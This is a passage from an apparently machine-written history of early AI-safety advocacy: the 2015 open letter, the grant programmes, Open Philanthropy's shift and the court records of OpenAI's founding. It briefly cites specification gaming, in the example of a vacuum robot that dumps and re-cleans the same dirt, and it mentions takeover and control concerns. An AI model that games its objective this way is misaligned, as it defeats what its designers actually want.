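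The letter ends with a one-sentence paragraph that calls the research "important and timely" and says that people can pursue concrete directions "today", a word meant for readers who thought the problem too remote to work on. The letter does not use the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "risk" or even "safety", and it does not ask anyone to slow down or any government to act.

They put the more contentious material in the attachment. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, begin with short-term questions about jobs, driverless cars, weapons and privacy. They then divide technical work on robustness into four areas:

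- Verification, or proving that a system has certain formal properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification has no unwanted effects: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security against deliberate manipulation.
- Control after the system has started running: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even a correct proof can fail to protect anyone, because φ may be false or ψ may be the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container and clean up the same dirt again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. Bostrom's example of an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces involves the same kind of mistake,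 but the vacuum cleaner example would not alarm a computer scientist.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not discuss machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks until its fifth page. It argues that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such machines negligible, and cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. It says that a chance that is more than negligible justifies a modest research budget, just as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. This argument does not need Bostrom's enormous numbers of future lives, and it is compatible with the AAAI panel's view because an unlikely event can still be worth insuring against. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer knows roughly how often houses burn and pays when one does, whereas research on a machine that nobody has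 built may turn out to be useless.

The long-term section also covers systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, such a system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar successor will reason correctly. MIRI had been working on this problem. Soares recalled that the institute compiled its technical agenda to prepare for Puerto Rico and that the priorities document cites the agenda extensively.

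### What a signature meant

Yudkowsky could therefore sign a mild letter knowing that his own institute's research problems were in the attachment. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed too, though he had published an essay titled "AI Won't Exterminate Us" the month before. He had his own reasons to agree, since he and Daniel Weld had called for safe software agents as early as 1994, and the drafters quoted their warning that society would reject such agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Weld had also signed by 14 January, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015). Etzioni is not on the Puerto Rico participant list, so he probably signed because of the text rather than anything he heard there.

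At least eight of the AAAI panel's 25 members, including both chairs, are among the letter's prominent signatories. They could have signed it without changing their minds since 2009. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Selman, who had contributed to both documents, said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about superintelligence and raise nearer concerns. An AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", he said, and a few people could study it. He doubted that extra computing power would produce an intelligence explosion, because many problems get exponentially harder as they get larger.

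This makes the letter poor evidence that many researchers had changed their minds. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". The signatures show that many researchers would publicly support safety research, but not how many were worried. That public support was new, and it helped anyone who wanted to work on safety without embarrassment. In 2016 Etzioni, who had signed the letter the year before, polled fellows of AAAI for *MIT Technology Review* and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter thought it would never arrive and about two-thirds thought it was more than 25 years away. Russell, who had also signed the letter, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether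 it would be dangerous.

The number of signatures also needs care, because more than 99 per cent of the signatories joined after the organisers had assembled the first names. On the day of release, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted "over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers", many of whom had come to the conference by invitation. The total soon passed 1,000, according to CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. It was nearly 7,000 when AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and it eventually reached 11,251.

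The organisers checked the later signatures by verifying e-mail addresses, filtering out spam and duplicates, and having someone review each name, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016). These checks can confirm that a signatory exists but give little indication of whether the person knows anything about AI. The early list is therefore better evidence of professional respectability than the larger total, which mainly measures public interest.

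### The letter in the press

The drafters had left apocalyptic claims out of the letter, but journalists added them to their coverage. On the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* led with Hawking and Musk. The BBC reported that experts had pledged to rein in AI research, although the letter contains no such pledge. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI*, written by a signatory, quoted the letter's mild sentences beneath an alarming headline.

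Popular Science accused such journalists of lying. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the magazine that the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. She was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. Musk then announced his donation to safety research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine later admitted in a note that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

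The headlines misrepresented the letter's text and attributed to every signatory a fear that only some of them held. But they reflected the reason for the letter better than its text did. The institute had been set up to reduce existential risks, and its best-known supporters had been talking about human extinction for months. Because the institute wanted famous names for publicity, it could hardly expect reporters to ignore what those people were famous for saying.

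The letter's mild wording did not satisfy every opponent. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the technology think tank ITIF, accused the movement of "Luddite-induced paranoia" and argued that it might reduce funding for AI. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed their agenda, that its aim was to keep AI research going, not to slow it down, and that investment in AI had grown during the debate. The letter supported their case well on these points because it proposed no restrictions, but it gave them less support on long-term danger, since researchers could sign it without believing in that danger.

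### Weapons and principles

The next major letter did ask for a restriction, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Russell suggested the letter, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and he and Toby Walsh presented it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories warned that weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention were feasible "within years, not decades". In January, Russell and the other drafters had listed it as an open question whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, or enforce one. The terms "offensive" and "meaningful" in the new letter left much of the definition to diplomats.

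This did not deter AI researchers. An early copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) counts 2,981 AI and robotics researchers separately from 17,190 other people, whereas January's count was a single total. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* now gives a total of 34,378 signatures. Etzioni signed again, as did Horvitz and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. They could support a ban without any view about superintelligence, because the danger came from armies using machines that worked as intended. The ban was a narrow version of the relinquishment that Joy had proposed in 2000, and Russell and Tegmark defended it by citing the same precedent he had, the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

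The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar on 5–8 January 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. The group was larger than the AAAI panel that had met there eight years earlier. The participants produced short principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. The Asilomar AI Principles later collected 5,720 signatures, about half as many as the 2015 letter, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

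The Asilomar principles are much more explicit about long-term danger than the letter. One calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and another for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that recursively improve themselves, a process the AAAI panel had doubted when it met at the same site. A third would allow superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The participants retreated on weapons, asking only that states avoid an arms race. The principles also kept some of the earlier flexibility by requiring only that efforts against existential risk be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a signatory who thought the risk was close to zero could agree and do almost nothing.

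## Grant records and the change of mind at Open Philanthropy

### Musk's gift

Four days after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter in January 2015, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them.

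The researchers had not quite said that, and the letter they signed never used the word "safety". The institute nevertheless gave the letter full credit when it announced the grants in July. It said that seeing such wide agreement had "moved Elon Musk to seed the research program" (reproduced in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The institute had organised the letter and received the money, so it had an interest in connecting the two.

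Musk was concerned about AI risk before the letter, but the signatures may be why he chose to fund a competition among researchers rather than give the $10 million to an organisation that already worked on the problem. A competition made sense only if enough researchers were willing to enter, and the letter was the best evidence available that they were.

### Three hundred applications

The institute issued its call for proposals on 22 January and gave applicants until 1 March. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) opens by citing the letter, but it also repeats the 2014 newspaper article's warning that creating such AI might be the last big event in human history. The letter's drafters had left that warning out. A researcher could sign without taking any position on extinction, but anyone who applied for the money would have seen the subject raised on the first page.

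The rules were broader than the introduction, and any project that focused on making AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, including labour market forecasts and summer schools for students. The institute gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable, but applicants could meet this priority by working on a near-term problem that looked like a first step. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. It wanted to fund work that other funders would not support, and it did not require applicants to have published on the subject.

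About 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. These applications are better evidence of interest than signatures, because applying takes more work. But the first round required little more than a summary of a few hundred words, a rough budget and a curriculum vitae, and researchers who needed money could apply without having a view about superintelligence.

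### Small grants and one large one

On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning projects that would share about $7 million. Musk supplied about $6 million of this and Open Philanthropy $1,186,000. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

Seven million dollars divided among 37 projects is about $189,000 each, or about $63,000 a year if every project lasted three years. Open Philanthropy later said that many of the projects averaged around $60,000 a year, which is less than one graduate student normally costs.

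The typical grant was even smaller than these figures suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* shows that $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, went to a research centre on AI strategy led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. It does not explain the difference, but the amounts announced in July were recommendations that still had to pass financial checks.

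| Basis for the average | Total | Projects | Per project | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total announced in July 2015 | $7.0 million | 37 | $189,000 | $63,000 |
| Same total without Bostrom's centre | $5.5 million | 36 | $153,000 | $51,000 |
| Total on the institute's later page | $6.5 million | 37 | $176,000 | $59,000 |

Some grants were much smaller. AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the grant to cover about a year of work by a part-time researcher.

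In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that the low costs surprised it and that it planned to find out more, though it had already recorded a likely reason. The call had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but the organisers later told finalists that bids below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. In its 2015 account of the grant, Open Philanthropy reported that several applicants had considered withdrawing because the money might not justify the paperwork. It thought this might explain why some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds and why few winners worked on deep learning. Deep learning was driving most of the excitement in AI, so the competition may have put off some of the researchers the organisers most needed to attract.

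The winners included established computer scientists and members of the small community around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Tom Dietterich of AAAI proposed to study how a learning system can behave cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, and the Center for Applied Rationality received $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers. Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi won grants while serving on the institute's scientific advisory board. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and the field was so small that the organisers could hardly have avoided every connection with the applicants. Still, these ties make the list of winners weaker evidence of interest among outsiders.

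### What Open Philanthropy's share paid for

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky had co-founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It followed the competition closely because it thought some good proposals might go unfunded. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million and required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years. A one-year project could use only the first year's money, so the institute could not spend its full budget if it chose many short projects. Open Philanthropy did not restrict its money in this way, and its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped applicants spread their costs over a longer period.

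The prospect of a grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over the selection. Dario Amodei, who had been sceptical of "friendly" AI on the 2011 call with Tallinn, was now one of its technical advisers and joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

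Open Philanthropy's staff also found it hard to get impartial information from an organisation that wanted their money. To help them decide how much to give, the institute gave them an estimate, based on a poll of reviewers, of how many proposals were high-quality. When the staff read the proposals themselves, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate suggested. They contributed anyway, partly because they did not want talented applicants to give up on the subject after a rejection.

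### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Three years earlier, Karnofsky had publicly explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the field's oldest organisation, to donors. In a June 2010 blog post, however, GiveWell (2010) had already published his view that AI carried enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion".

Karnofsky gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012. He asked readers to suppose the institute had built a superintelligent machine and believed its goal to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and that by the institute's own argument even a small mistake would be fatal.

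His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out which action would maximise some quantity and explains the result to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool, because it displays the best route and the user decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent and could even help people design a safe agent later. He accused the institute of assuming, without argument, that advanced AI would be an agent.

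He also doubted that the institute's scenario would arise. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared such work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky complained of weak arguments, few measurable achievements and a 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also thought an institute making such important claims should have been able to win more impressive supporters. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both speak he suspected they disagreed with the institute about safety. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered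 clearly in writing.

Karnofsky ended by listing what might change his mind, including "more impressive achievements and/or endorsements". His later account is easier to trust because he had said what kind of evidence would persuade him before he saw it.

### How a sceptic changed his mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky published *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal account. He wrote that in his early years of thinking about the Singularity Institute, its lack of expert support had been "the most important data point about it". He had assumed that an important subject must have experts, and that if computer scientists ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents.

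That assumption began to weaken when Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that most of their colleagues had no particular objection to the arguments but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. His staff began a brief investigation in January 2014 and spoke to several senior computer scientists, including Russell and Dietterich. By June, he guessed that the field's inaction did not come from justified confidence, and he hoped to make the subject a priority. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, so Karnofsky was already moving towards Bostrom's position before the public reacted to the book.

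Karnofsky nevertheless described that reaction as the most dramatic reason for his change of mind. He had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to what MIRI had said for years, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem, and friends in machine learning told Karnofsky that many of the points were new to their colleagues. None of the researchers he read used his own argument about tools.

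Karnofsky had made a prediction about experts, and its failure was a good reason to doubt the theory behind it. But the failure showed only that experts had no well-known refutation of the argument, not that the argument was right, since people who have never thought about a claim cannot confirm it either. Karnofsky accepted something close to this, concluding that no existing academic field had the relevant expertise.

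The Puerto Rico conference was the next large influence. Two people attended for Open Philanthropy, and their reports convinced Karnofsky that his theory of hidden counterarguments was wrong. He was more careful about the letter, writing that he had not taken it as "a clear endorsement of the arguments in *Superintelligence*", because its statements were so broad.

Open Philanthropy had given the letter more prominence at the time. In a March 2015 update, it called the conference "a major update" and put the letter first among its reasons. It thought the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of qualified people saw real risks and useful research to do. It then mentioned Musk's $10 million gift. But Musk had said he was giving because of the signatories, so his gift was not independent evidence that they were right.

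In its 2015 review of AI risk, Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know whether the letter's signatories wanted research on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If they wanted it, their opinion carried weight, and if they had signed without considering the question, people well placed to examine the danger were failing to do so. In 2012 Karnofsky had treated experts' lack of interest as evidence against the cause, but his organisation now treated it as a reason to act. His conversations in San Francisco explain this change better than the letter does.

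Technical progress also influenced Karnofsky. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. He now thought that such methods might make agents easier to build than tools, and that modern AI might be much harder to understand from the inside than he had assumed. MIRI had also become better run. After studying the history of philanthropy, he found the arguments for speculative, long-term giving stronger. He was living with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and wrote that his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". That may be true, although people are poor at judging how much their friends influence them.

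### The fear of arriving too late

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed in the danger but was not sure that work on it needed Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on. The success of Bostrom's book, the letter and Musk's gift had made AI risk look more important, but they might also have made it less neglected. Karnofsky said in 2016 that the events that had convinced him might have convinced enough other people to make the cause "no longer promising just as I saw the case for it". His organisation had already written in March 2015 that it was unsure how "crowded" the subject was and would watch what Musk's money left unfunded.

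Working on the competition helped settle the matter, because there were more good proposals than Musk's share could pay for. By September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that AI risk had become a higher priority and that the staff were considering a full-time hire. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* confirms that the staff first put significant time into the grant, then came to believe the cause might justify a full-time employee, and then began a trial with Daniel Dewey, who had helped the Future of Life Institute run the competition.

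Karnofsky announced in 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority that year. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his blog post with the same main title as the earlier review, described the cause as still highly neglected. By then Musk was giving his attention and significant funding to OpenAI. Karnofsky also thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. That estimate had risen during 2015, and it gave him a reason to hurry that had little to do with who had signed the open letters.

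### The evaluation of April 2017

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about a year and a half into the projects. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per project, and 87 workshops, including events that grant-holders only took part in. Neither figure measures how much of the work would have happened without the competition.

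Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He found another nine promising and thought they probably would not have happened without the money. But he thought at least some of the six policy and strategy projects might well have gone ahead anyway, and that eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work regardless. The call was meant for research that would otherwise go undone, but a good part of the money seems to have gone to people who were already convinced.

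About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that the competition would have funded the extra proposals without its grant. Two years later it was less sure, because the institute might have funded some of them by making other awards smaller. It concluded that its money had probably made only a small difference to the competition's wider benefits.

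The staff had also become more worried that some researchers might relabel their projects as safety work and carry on with what they would have done anyway. The broad wording of the letter and the call made this easy, since almost any research on reliable software could count as making AI "robust". That wording helped the institute win support from respected people, but it also made it harder to tell whether they had changed what they worked on.

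### Funders as witnesses

These documents are unusually frank for a charity's public records. Open Philanthropy admitted to causing a misunderstanding over the public announcement of its grant, and Lempel doubted whether the competition had been worth the time he spent on it. But Dewey was evaluating a competition he had helped to run, and staff at the Future of Life Institute reviewed the evaluation before publication. Open Philanthropy mostly left projects unnamed to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it thought had gone badly.

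The most useful records are those written before anyone knew the outcome. Karnofsky's June 2014 statement rules out the letter as the source of his interest, and the 2012 critique supports his later claim that endorsements mattered to him. His memory was good but not perfect. In 2016 he wrote that he had attended the 2011 Singularity Summit, but the post he linked as evidence was from 2010 and said he would attend the 2010 summit, though he may have attended both.

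Karnofsky's opinion also directly influenced Open Philanthropy's funding. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary published in September 2016, he called his shift from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in the organisation's decision to work on AI risk. Few donors explain so openly how one person's beliefs shaped their spending. Even so, he could not know what he would have done without the book or the conference. Given his view in June 2014, Open Philanthropy would probably have funded some work on AI risk anyway, perhaps later and on a smaller scale. It could not have contributed to this competition without Musk's gift.

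The evaluation also describes one effect of the letter on a government funder. Open Philanthropy's "understanding" was that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to the institute's call in one of the foundation's requests for proposals, which concerned intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The letter had not asked any government to act, so this extended its influence. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had heard the reason for the contact from Munoz-Avila or from Russell, who had helped write the letter. It also suspected that publicity around the competition had influenced a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection.

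## Court records on the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. By December he was co-chairman of OpenAI, a laboratory that planned to build advanced AI. He left its board in 2018, and in 2024 he sued the company and two fellow founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Before and during the trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, lawyers made public many of the e-mails the founders wrote while planning the laboratory.

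### Public warnings, 2014 and 2015

Musk had been warning about AI for months before he promised the money. He had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in an October 2014 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he compared work on AI to summoning a demon and suggested that governments should oversee the work.

The book cannot have started Musk's worry about AI if his lawyers' account is right. According to his first *Complaint* (2024), he became increasingly concerned after a conversation around 2012 with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who stressed the dangers of AI. At the end of 2013, before the book came out, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he tried to raise the money to buy it instead.

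The lawyers mentioned one early text, Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, which was then 24 years old. They worked its title into their argument and wrote that Musk's concerns "mirrored" those of Joy and Stephen Hawking, but they did not claim that Musk had read the essay. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in federal court, a different legal team replaced Joy with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just won a Nobel Prize.

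Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and advises them. In a blog post of 25 February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote of the danger that "we should fight it", and said it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss it as very distant. In early March he argued for government regulation.

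The influence of earlier writing is easier to see in Altman's case than in Musk's. Altman recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and he thanked Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, for reading drafts. He had already written in 2014 that general AI would be "the biggest development in technology ever", but that remark was about how much AI would change. The book and these conversations may therefore have turned an existing interest into alarm.

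### The launch announcement

Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December. The organisation was three days old, and no panel of experts had debated the text, though it resembles a position statement. Its authority came from the researchers it listed and from donors, including Musk, Altman and Peter Thiel, who had together committed $1 billion.

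That commitment was so large partly because of how a smaller figure would sound to readers. Musk had told Brockman that the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He later testified that he had given about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.

The announcement was aimed at people OpenAI might hire. Musk wrote while drafting its opening with Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Brockman and Sutskever therefore asked for little openly, saying only that they hoped the laboratory's goal and structure were "what matters most to the best in the field".

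Their claims were much milder than Altman's in February. They expected AI's limitations to keep shrinking until, "in the extreme case", it matched people at virtually every intellectual task. They gave no date and said it was equally hard to imagine how much such AI could help or damage society. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

The founders did mention safety in their announcement, but only in one word. In the copy reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December did not contain "safely" either, so somebody seems to have added it in the three days before the announcement, and somebody has probably removed it since.

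### What the founders wrote to each other

Altman wrote in February 2015 that people should fight superhuman AI, but on 25 May he e-mailed Musk a plan to build it. In the e-mail, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Vinge had also believed that AI could not be stopped, but he favoured making people more intelligent. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and staff would earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation".

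A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation backed Open Philanthropy. If it was unclear what was good for the world, the five would decide. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

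According to both complaints, Altman also approached Musk in March about an open letter to the US government on regulating AI, and they began to look for influential signatories. Hassabis heard rumours of the letter and wrote to Musk in April. Musk replied that regulation, done well, "may very well accelerate AI in the long term", because a disaster without regulation might lead to a ban. By June the laboratory had taken priority. Altman wanted to delay the letter until the project was under way, and he offered to leave Musk's name off it.

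They apparently never published it. In the 2024 *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers wrote that it came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures. But those details belong to the Future of Life Institute's letter of January 2015, which the institute's website misdates to 28 October. The corresponding passage of the *Second Amended Complaint* does not include the claim.

When the founders discussed control in the autumn, Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", even if that meant less time for Tesla and SpaceX. Brockman told Musk that he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning", which he called the best way to become "a leading research institution".

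On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the released copy warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. The message linked to "Should AI Be Open?" by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with LessWrong readers. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Within an hour Sutskever replied that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing it was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk wrote back "Yup" in agreement.

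The founders were blunter in private than in their announcement.

| Subject | Launch announcement | E-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI "could damage society" | "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" |
| Competitors | None named | "someone other than Google" |
| Ambition | "a leading research institution" | "the first general AI" |
| Publishing | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" | "totally OK to not share the science" |

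### The quarrel with Larry Page

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI essentially came about because Google co-founder Larry Page, in an argument, called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. In the 2024 *Complaint*'s account of the argument, Musk warned that machines might make people extinct, and Page answered that this would merely be "the next stage of evolution".

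Musk had told the story to an interviewer and to his biographer before he sued, so he did not invent it for the trial. It does suit a plaintiff who wants to appear as humanity's defender rather than as a competitor.

The date of the argument is a bigger problem, because the complaint puts it in 2013 and *The New York Times* has placed it at a party for Musk's birthday in July 2015. The two men may have argued more than once. If the quarrel happened in 2013, two years passed before Musk helped to found a laboratory, and he did so after Altman suggested it. If it happened in July 2015, he had already agreed to Altman's plan. The quarrel probably explains why Musk distrusted Google in particular, but the evidence that it alone led to OpenAI is weak.

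### The verdict

By the time of the trial, Musk's two claims were that the defendants had broken a charitable trust created by his donations and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. The nine-member jury was advisory, so its findings did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The judge adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

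The verdict was that Musk's claims came too late, so it did not settle whether the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit, whether Altman had "feigned altruism", as Musk's lawyers alleged, or whether Musk himself wanted safety or control. The court also did not consider whether the early warnings about AI were right. When Musk testified that the worst outcome was "that AI kills everyone", the judge told him not to make such statements again.

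The exhibits are more useful than the lawyers' summaries of them. The lawyers had mistaken one open letter for another, and the figures given for Musk's donations also varied. He had claimed $100 million on Twitter, the 2024 complaint put the total at more than $44 million, and under oath he accepted a figure of $38 million in cash. The rent he paid for OpenAI's offices may explain part of the difference. But the e-mails are also an imperfect source, because each side picked the ones that helped its case.

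### Belief, rivalry and recruitment

Each side accused the other of using the warnings to hide its real motives. Musk's lawyers said Altman had pretended to share his fears to get his money and contacts. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk cared about beating Google in the AI race, not about the non-profit. The defendants also said Musk sued to help xAI, the competing company he had started in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

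The best evidence that the founders believed the warnings is that they repeated them when doing so could lose them funding. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company that Musk would initially control, Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure could make him the dictator. They also criticised AI experts who ignored safety because they did not really expect to build general AI. Musk, their largest donor, replied that he had had enough and would stop funding them unless they committed to the non-profit. Altman's May 2015 message to Musk is weaker evidence, because Altman was seeking support from a rich man whose fears about AI were well known.

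The records contain just as much evidence of rivalry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". By December he thought that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because its staff lacked urgency. Brockman testified that when Musk left in 2018, he told employees that catching up mattered most and that there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Josh Achiam, a researcher, objected that racing would be reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues gave Achiam a trophy reading "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Both witnesses, Brockman and Achiam, held large stakes in OpenAI, worth some $30 billion in Brockman's case, so they had reason to make Musk look careless.

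The warnings also helped with hiring. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but the published version says only that the work is difficult. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated the staff but wanted to reassure them. Twelve former employees later told the court that the mission had attracted them to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). A mission can attract only people who care about it, so its usefulness in hiring does not show that the founders were insincere about it.

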